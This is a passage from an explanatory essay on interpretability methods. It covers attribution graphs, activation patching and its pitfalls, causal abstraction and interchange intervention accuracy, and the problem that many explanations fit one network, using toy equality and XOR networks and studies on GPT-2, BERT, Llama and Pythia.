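Other results matched the graph less closely. The model's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. In broader tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. The graph was much worse at predicting effects many layers later. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces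 features in an image generator, likewise runs its tests in the original model, because a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict that model's behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It is still useful, because published examples alone would not show how often the method fails. Other researchers can now look for failures themselves, using the software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which makes these graphs for openly available models.

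One cause of failure is that the method holds attention fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. The interaction between harm and refusal that disrupted multiple-choice answers also occurred in how the model directed its attention, so the graph missed it too.

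### Activations that never occur naturally

Researchers often want to remove the information in one part of a network without supplying another input. They may set the part's activation to 0 or to its average over many inputs. But the network may never produce these values itself, and its response to them may reveal little about its normal operation. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre of the circle, a value the neurons never produce.

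Averages can mislead even in the equality network. Over the sixteen inputs, each of the first two hidden units has an average activation of 0.25. Setting both to 0.25 makes d₁₂ equal to 0.5, although the actual inputs only produce 0 or 1. The network's output is then the same as if the first pair were always "different". Setting both units to 0 gives the same output as if the pair were always "same". Both choices replace the information about the first pair with a definite answer instead of removing it.

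The usual remedy is to patch in activations from another real input, but this can also create impossible combinations. If one patches the first hidden unit from a run on (1, 0, 1, 0) into a run on (0, 1, 1, 0), the first two hidden units are both active, which no input can cause. Patching both units at once avoids this, but one has to know that they belong together.

The Dallas experiments are open to the same objection, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which the features never take on their own. The best reply is that general damage might stop a model from outputting "Austin" but would hardly make it output "Sacramento". The California features also came from another prompt, so nobody had optimised them to produce that word. But the researchers had some freedom, since they usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest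 effect.

### Back-up parts and duplicate causes

If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, the bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. A test that removes one rock at a time would therefore suggest that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that in standard usage such causes are not necessary for their effects. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have hit a moment later, this is *preemption*.

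Self-repair in language models is a form of preemption. When researchers disable the attention heads that copy the name "Mary" in GPT-2, back-up heads that normally contribute little take over. Mueller proposes disabling the parts already found and then searching again, which reveals the back-ups.

Simultaneous causes are harder to find because no single removal gives a clue. The equality network has a case of this on (1, 0, 1, 0), where it answers "alike" both because the gap is 0 and because the subtraction is large. Suppose one patches in activations from (0, 0, 1, 0), which should give "not alike":

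| Units patched | Total before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.98 | alike |
| The gap units | −0.98 | alike |
| The unit that holds d₁₂ for the subtraction | −0.99 | alike |
| All of these | 0.01 | not alike |

Testing one path at a time would suggest that neither matters. But patching in the opposite direction, from (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0), reveals both, because each path alone then changes the answer. Mueller recommends both removing a possible cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Testing every combination of parts would be more thorough but is infeasible, because the 144 heads of a small GPT-2 have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

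It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model, and that duplicate parts usually add to one another's effects, so removing one makes a measurable difference. Missing a few parts of a circuit might also be acceptable, but Mueller argues that every study could miss the same kinds of information, because models may store some kinds redundantly more often than others. Until researchers know whether they do, a list of parts found by removing them one at a time is best treated as incomplete.

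### Neurons that respond to what is missing

Neural networks use the absence of concepts, much as a doctor may rule out a disease because a patient lacks a symptom. Most explanation methods miss these absences. Under the interventional definition in *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a neuron encodes the absence of a concept for a given input if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation.

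For example, the equality network's first hidden unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is active on (1, 0, 1, 0) partly because x₂ is absent. Its activation is 1, and raising x₂ to 1 lowers it to 0. But if absence is represented by 0, x₂ gets a Shapley score of 0, since it already has that value. Heatmaps of photographs have the same limitation, because they can only highlight what is in the picture.

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to standard methods. The first is to explain how a classifier recognises an Irish setter by computing heatmaps for the "Irish setter" output on photographs of other dogs as well as setters. If the classifier relies on the absence of a spaniel's snout, the snout gets a negative score in photographs of spaniels. The second is to look for the images that lower a neuron's activation most, as well as those that raise it most.

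They tested the second idea on networks that classify photographs. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random patch, but only 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the neuron least. The drop with the chosen patches was therefore not merely a reaction to damaged images. The effect was much smaller in a vision transformer, where the average went from −0.14 to −0.18 with random patches and −0.24 with the chosen ones.

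Overlooking how a model uses the absence of a feature can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. On images with this pattern reversed, its accuracy fell to 2%. They then trained a model with a penalty for using patches as evidence that a lesion was benign, which raised accuracy on the reversed images to 41%. This model recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with patches, because it treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising both uses raised accuracy on the reversed images to 59% and the share of malignant lesions recognised to 43%. On images without patches, the model did as well as one trained on unbiased data, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had largely removed the bias. However, the model still missed 57% of malignant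 lesions with patches, which suggests that a good deal of the bias remained.

Attribution graphs can miss causes in a similar way, because by default they show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph leaves them out. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were active in either. This method works only if someone thinks of the right comparison, because nearly all of the replacement model's millions of features are inactive on any one prompt.

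## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can write down a complete algorithm that people understand and test whether a network carries it out, instead of searching the network part by part. The theory of *causal abstraction* defines when the algorithm and the network match. It is the most developed account of when a description at Marr's algorithmic level is true of a network.

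### The matching condition

The obvious algorithm for the equality task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is true if the first pair is "same", B₂ is true if the second pair is "same", and the output is "alike" if B₁ equals B₂. This algorithm is itself a causal model, so one can intervene on it. Setting B₁ to false, for example, makes the output "alike" exactly when the second pair is "different", whatever the first pair is.

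Comparing the algorithm with the network requires two translations. The *alignment map*, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A second function, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

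To compute the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm under it. Both sides must give the same value for every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so an algorithm that gets the network's ordinary outputs wrong does not meet this condition.

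The simplest alignment maps sort the network's variables into groups. In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm has its own group, no two groups overlap, and the activations in a group determine the variable's value. Geiger and colleagues give this alignment for the equality network:

| Variable in the algorithm | Group in the network | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| The four inputs | x₁ to x₄ | Unchanged |
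| B₁ | First and second hidden units | True if their activations are equal |
| B₂ | Third and fourth hidden units | True if their activations are equal |
| Output | Output unit | "Alike" if the activation is 0 |
| None | Second hidden layer | Ignored |

According to *Causal Abstraction*, any such map amounts to three operations. Here, the first drops the second hidden layer. The second merges the first two hidden units into one variable, which can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the inputs are 0s and 1s. The third merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into a single value, "different". The algorithm therefore doesn't record which member of a pair was larger, a detail that never affects the answer.

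Leaving out such details can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. The philosopher Stephen Yablo discussed a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson made it peck is misleading, because it would have pecked at scarlet too. Saying that the activations (1, 0) made the network answer "alike" is misleading in the same way, because (0, 1) would have had the same effect.

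The condition holds for the equality network only because ω excludes some interventions. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), setting the first hidden unit to 200 gives "not alike". The first two units now differ, so B₁ should be false and the algorithm would output "alike". But no input of 0s and 1s can produce an activation of 200, so ω does not translate this intervention. A causal abstraction therefore describes a network's behavior only for activations that its inputs can produce.

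### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can stay within this range by using activation patching, which they call an *interchange intervention*. They take activations from the network's run on one input, the *source*, and insert them into its run on another, the *base*. They then make the same swap in the algorithm to find what the network should answer if it matches the algorithm.

Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), and we copy the values of the first two hidden units, which carry B₁, from the source to the base.

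| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Network's output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | not alike | not alike | alike |
| B₁ and B₂ in the algorithm | true, false | false, true | false, false |
| Algorithm's answer | not alike | not alike | alike |

The algorithm correctly predicts that the output will change from 0.01 to 0. The base and the source both have the answer "not alike", so the swap cannot have worked by carrying over a finished answer from either one.

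*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Sixteen possible bases and sixteen possible sources give 256 swaps for B₁ and 256 for B₂. Another 4,096 swaps take B₁ and B₂ from separate sources. The equality network passes every test, so its IIA is 100%. If B₁ were aligned with the first hidden unit alone, only 176 of the 256 swaps for B₁ would give the predicted answer, an IIA of 69%. Leaving the network unchanged would score 50%.

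An IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee that the matching condition holds. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the algorithm's final output and ignores its variables and their connections. Suppose a rival algorithm counts the 1s in each pair, adds the two counts and checks whether the total is even. Aligning these counts with the same hidden units as before still gives the predicted answer for every swap. But the matching condition fails, as it did in the earlier counting story, because the hidden units are 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1) and so can't distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 2. *PLOT* (2026) also notes that a high IIA supports a match on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

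### Rotating the activations first

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of the equality network so that each variable would have its own units. Training does little to encourage this separation, because the next layer can use any mixture of units. *Abstraction under translation* allows for such mixtures by first re-expressing the activations in new coordinates with a reversible function, then grouping the coordinates as before.

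Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a network that computes AND. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs, but rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first input's value from the source should give 1 AND 1, which is true.

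| | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with h₁ copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Copying the first unit fails because each unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If we copy the first coordinate and then undo this rotation, the network gives the predicted answer.

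In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the same researchers introduced *distributed alignment search* to find it:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of coordinates to hold the variable.
2. Take many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the answer that each swap should give.
3. Rotate the activations for both inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
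4. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the predicted ones, without changing the network's own weights, and repeat.

They tried this on networks that had learned the equality task from examples, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. The networks were always correct, even for objects that were not in the training data. A brute-force search for groups of units that matched B₁ and B₂ gave an IIA of only 0.60 in the first hidden layer, and the unit-by-unit alignment closest to the learned rotation gave 0.73. With a rotation, the IIA in a network with 16 units per layer was 0.88 when each variable had one coordinate, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. These figures are slightly inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to find the rotation.

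Two checks make the result more convincing. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its IIA in that layer stayed at about 0.5, no better than chance. The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks, which could not do the task. The search did not raise the IIA in small networks, but it raised it somewhat when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. A search over a large enough hidden layer can therefore find a partial match in a network that has learned nothing.

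A variable can be misdescribed even when the score is perfect. In a second experiment, the researchers used BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence about a taxi, but adding "not" to both sentences would reverse the relation. The model matched an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But a further rotation split the entailment variable almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. At that point, BERT was storing the words separately and had not yet computed how they were related. The same test found no such parts in the equality networks, which suggests that those networks do represent sameness.

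Researchers have since used these methods on larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for instance, concludes that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months.

The definition becomes more doubtful as it permits stranger translations than rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one variable, D₁, is true if the first pair is the same, and another, D₂, is the final answer. No variable compares the second pair by itself. But D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair is the same, so a reversible change of variables turns this circuit into the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. Setting B₁ to false requires fixing D₁ at false and rewriting the rule for D₂ so that D₂ is true when the second pair is different.

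Many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it does in a minimal sense, because anyone who knows the translation can control the circuit as the algorithm specifies. But they doubt that saying so explains much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the translation, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task.

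### When a state represents something

If the equality network matches the algorithm, we might say that its third and fourth hidden units *represent* whether the second pair is the same. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three conditions for such claims from the philosophy of cognitive science. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Harding considers these conditions building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

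The two units that carry B₂ meet all three:

- **Information.** On all sixteen inputs, their activations are equal exactly when x₃ equals x₄.
- **Use.** On (0, 0, 1, 0), setting both to 0 changes the answer to "alike", which would be correct if the second pair were the same.
- **Possible error.** If one runs the network on (0, 0, 1, 1) but copies these two units from (0, 0, 1, 0), they indicate "different" for a pair that is the same. The network then outputs 0.01, "not alike", which is wrong.

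A property that a probe can detect but the network does not use fails the second condition. The third condition is more controversial. Harding includes it because people often want to explain why a model failed. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model can represent a word's part of speech incorrectly.

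*Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the definition of representation need not require the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. The first objection may be right about the definition, but researchers who want to explain a mistake still need a standard for saying that an internal state was wrong.

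### Why a less accurate algorithm may explain more

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that an exact algorithm may not provide that standard. For example, a network might compare pairs drawn from ten shapes and follow the usual algorithm, except that it treats a square and a diamond as the same when they form the second pair. Given two circles followed by a square and a diamond, it wrongly outputs "alike". The natural explanation is that it treated the square and the diamond as the same shape.

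The usual algorithm has an IIA of 98%, because it fails for two of the 100 possible second pairs (a square and a diamond in either order). In a second algorithm, B₂ is true if the second pair is the same *or consists of a square and a diamond*. This algorithm matches the network exactly, so by the strict definition the network implements it. But its rule for B₂ includes the exception, so B₂ is never wrong, and the algorithm doesn't explain the network's wrong answer as a mistake.

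Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the usual algorithm. If some larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the usual algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Simpler algorithms may also be better guides to new cases. As with the ideal gas law, the answer to this puzzle seems to be that people can use the simple algorithm if they also state where it fails. "It compares the pairs but confuses squares with diamonds" is as accurate as the second algorithm and also identifies the error. But the exceptions have to be few and specific, or people could excuse any mismatch by calling it a misrepresentation.

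An algorithm can also reach high accuracy while specifying very little about how the network computes its answer. Suppose an algorithm's only intermediate variable is the final answer. If we align this variable with the whole first hidden layer of the equality network, every swap transfers the source's answer and the IIA is 100%, even though the algorithm describes no steps. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) therefore treat faithfulness and the strength of a hypothesis as competing goals in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

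Researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to add three numbers. They could find each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In between, every hypothesis that specified a partial sum was only partly accurate. The most accurate hypothesis was that the model had already added the first two numbers, probably because it processes the input from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. The researchers then let different algorithms apply to different inputs, and used an algorithm without intermediate steps where none of the others fitted. At every level of faithfulness, these combinations explained more inputs than any single algorithm did.

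A middling IIA can also help researchers find what an algorithm lacks. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to compute "(p and q) or r", where each of p, q and r was true half the time. One place in the model seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always worked, and found that the groups differed in whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is r, so a place that holds only r looks as if it holds the answer.

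A calculation supports this reading. If only r is copied, the swap goes wrong when r is false in the source and the two inputs disagree about "p and q". That happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 of cases, which would give an IIA of 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. They added "p and q" to the algorithm as a variable and repeated the process until they had recovered every step. This partly answers the complaint in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that researchers normally have to specify the whole algorithm before they can test any of it.

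### Predicting answers to new versions of a task

Finding an algorithm takes considerable work, and it is more useful if it also holds for new inputs, since one could look up the outputs for inputs already tested. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and also knows up from down. If the child really uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, they should be able to handle pairs of arrows without further teaching. If they fail, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented only a narrower kind.

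Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested a similar idea, mostly on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used algorithms that earlier research had matched to the model to predict whether it would answer new versions of a task correctly. One task asks whether a price lies between two limits, and the algorithm checks the price against each limit and combines the results. Changing dollars to lira lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, although the change should make no difference to the algorithm.

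Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, takes from the new prompt the activations that carry one of the algorithm's variables and copies them into older prompts that the model answered correctly. If those answers then change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly for the new prompt, and its answer to that prompt is probably right.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two standard methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The second task in the table is the one in which John gives a drink to Mary.

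| Method | Prices, familiar prompts | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar prompts | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of these methods on familiar prices but hardly better than guessing once the currency changed. It had presumably learned signs of a correct answer specific to the familiar prompts. The performance of counterfactual simulation dropped much less. Across five tasks, each changed in two ways, it was the best method in eight of the ten new settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

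This is good evidence that a match can be useful beyond the inputs used to establish it, but the advantage depends on having a good algorithm. The model's confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785) on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, for which researchers know only a very incomplete algorithm. Confidence also did better (0.931 against 0.860) when the researchers lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task. The method is also slower, because it runs the model once for every older prompt.

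A higher IIA generally went with better predictions of whether the model would answer correctly, but this no longer held as the IIA approached 1. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but predicted this poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes those states easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. If two alignments have a similar IIA, they recommend choosing the one that better predicts the model's errors.

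## When many explanations fit the same network

If an alignment map can be any function, matching a network to an algorithm is too easy. Philosophers ran into this problem long before deep learning, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

### Stones, walls and computers

According to an early view, an object carries out a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's steps so that both occur in the same order. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that by this standard every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. In 1992, John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its moving molecules would match the program's steps.

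On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), for example, the equality algorithm goes through three states. It receives the input, finds that the first two values are equal and the last two are not, and outputs "not alike". If a stone cools from 30 to 29 to 28 degrees and we pair these temperatures with the three states in order, the stone has carried out the algorithm, and by the same reasoning it has carried out every other computation with three states.

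David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the pairing must also hold in circumstances that didn't occur, and that each part of the computation's state needs its own part of the object. The stone has no part that carries B₁ (whether the first pair is the same), so nobody can set B₁ to false and get the answer "alike". Causal abstraction makes similar demands. Geiger and colleagues say people have presumed that such demands would defeat these "triviality arguments", but they regard a theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, and it applies to causal abstraction.

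### Five conditions and a lookup table

The theorem concerns interventions that swap values between inputs. It states that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions, provided that the alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations:

- One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
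- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations, so every layer keeps all the information in the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second condition. The equality network does not meet it because its first hidden layer loses information about the inputs, and this loss made it possible to refute the counting explanation. If a few spare units in that layer had kept a faint trace of the raw inputs, a flexible enough map could have recovered the counts from them.

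The proof can be illustrated with another network that solves the equality task and produces different activations for each of its sixteen inputs. Each input can be read as a binary number, so (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2 and (1, 0, 1, 1) is 11. The map re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and it can set every coordinate to the input's number. With two coordinates, input 2 becomes (2, 2) and input 11 becomes (11, 11). The input's number determines every variable of every algorithm, so either coordinate can stand for any variable.

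We now copy the first coordinate from input 11 into the run on input 2. No input produces the result, (11, 2), so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. If the algorithm first works out B₁ and then finds the answer from B₁ and the second pair, both pairs count as "different" after the swap. The answer should then be "alike", so we choose activations that lead to "alike". If the algorithm's only inner variable is the final answer, the swap should carry over "not alike" from input 11, so we choose activations that lead to "not alike".

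There are 240 such mixed combinations, and we can always choose the right activations for each because activations can take uncountably many values. The proof repeats this at each layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables. The resulting map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output them. A perfect match of this kind is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

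### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train three kinds of alignment map. With the simplest, they left the units unchanged and searched for groups of them. The second kind rotated the activations, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network.

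The first experiment used a small network trained on the equality task, with each object represented by four numbers. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the comparisons were stored. On a network with random weights, the flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs.

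The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences by naming the person who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The algorithm had one inner variable, which represented the order of the names. In the openly available Pythia family, only the two largest models tested learned the task, yet the flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers gave near-perfect scores from the start of training.

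The theorem covers only models that solve the task, so these experiments on untrained models reveal a separate problem. If a model completes the sentences correctly only after a map has altered its activations, the map must have learned part of the task.

The flexible maps did not always succeed. On the equality task, an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. Geiger and colleagues describe the maps in these experiments as strikingly difficult to find. That description fits this result but not the perfect scores on untrained language models.

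### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations can fit the same network even without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where it means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer. They asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability rule out all but one explanation of a network, and trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

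One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tried two common strategies. In the first, they ran every possible subset of the network's parts on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. In the second strategy, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100% that they could not reduce, including some for each algorithm. The two strategies together produced 45,702 explanations.

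A simpler example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. The circuit's inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and its two units, h₁ and h₂, feed an output of 3h₁ − 2h₂.

| a, b | h₁ = ReLU(a + b) | h₂ = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each unit has three possible activations. If we count any activation above 0 as "true", the unit computes OR, and if we count only the highest as "true", it computes AND. We can therefore interpret h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, or the other way round. Both interpretations fit every row, since XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false.

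An intervention settles this case. In the run on (1, 0), both units are 1. If we replace h₁ with 2, its value on (1, 1), the output becomes 4, which is "true". This is the right output if h₁ is OR, because OR was already true on (1, 0) and the replacement should change nothing. It is the wrong output if h₁ is AND, because turning AND on should have made the output "false". In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, however, all 159 mappings had already passed tests of this kind.

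The researchers repeated the experiment with many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which a strategy found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts for the first strategy are underestimates because the researchers examined only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

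It is less clear how much these numbers matter. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units run the same algorithm, so many of the 910,000 may differ in ways that few people would care about. XOR also has only four possible inputs, while a network with hidden layers of five units has 40 weights besides its constants, so most of the network is free to vary. When the researchers trained networks with three units per layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly after that.

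Large language models perform far more varied tasks, but they also have far more parts. The researchers could not search a large network completely, but they examined the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in those layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### Allowing only linear maps

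The most direct response to the theorem is to allow only rotations and other linear maps, as most researchers already do. A rotation cannot store a table of 240 hand-picked answers. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps also rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as they should if they measure something about the model.

Allowing only linear maps assumes in advance how networks represent things, which is partly what researchers use these tests to find out. If a network stored a variable in a non-linear form, as some small recurrent networks do, a linear search would wrongly suggest that the variable was missing. Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of this in a pretrained large language model, so the assumption is reasonable for now. Linear maps are not entirely reliable either, because Sutter and colleagues found that they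 sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss what a network does, while more flexible maps can appear to reveal computations the network doesn't perform. There is no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers who trained probes to read properties from activations had the same argument years earlier and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case, but admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. They recommend deciding case by case.

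### Requiring the match to hold for new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer not to rule out any kind of map in advance. They count any match under some map as an implementation in a minimal sense, but not always as a good explanation. People usually want to explain more than one fixed list of inputs and outputs. They want to know how the network will handle untried inputs, what will happen after further training, and whether the network can do a task that nobody has fully defined.

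Their hard case is the circuit M*, which computes whether the first pair is the same (D₁) and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs at once (D₂). However, a change of variables turns M* into the usual equality algorithm.

New inputs can separate the two. Suppose that a system built like M* has memorised the rule for D₂ with ten different shapes, which means 10,000 combinations of four. It then meets an eleventh shape and learns to tell whether any pair that includes it is the same. There are only 21 such pairs. If the system used the usual algorithm, it could now answer every question about the new shape. But M* would still have 4,641 new combinations to memorise, so it would probably fail. (It could succeed if its rule for D₂ secretly compared the pairs, but then the diagram of M* would have left out a step.)

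Experiments support this approach. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. Their maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual test on randomly held-out examples would not have exposed the problem. By contrast, the linear matches that Huang and colleagues used helped predict which new versions of a task a language model would get right.

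The requirement depends on someone deciding which new inputs matter, since a map that works for new names might fail on a new sentence structure. It is also of little use when there are hardly any new inputs to try. The XOR networks, for example, have only four possible inputs, so a researcher can only add noise to those.

### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps a network can have more than one good explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

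Researchers have used this defence in a dispute about searching for directions in a model's activations. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that intervening along a direction can change the model's output by activating a "dormant" pathway that the model does not normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction still lets people predict and control the model.

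This defence works as long as the explanations agree about everything people want to use them for. Suppose an XOR network contains two circuits that each compute the right answer alone. Either circuit is enough to predict the output, but an engineer who relies on one explanation and removes that circuit may find that the network still computes XOR, because the other circuit remains. The engineer needs to know about both, so the two explanations are better understood as incomplete parts of a larger one. Control over a few tested inputs is also too low a standard, since the maps for untrained language models met it.

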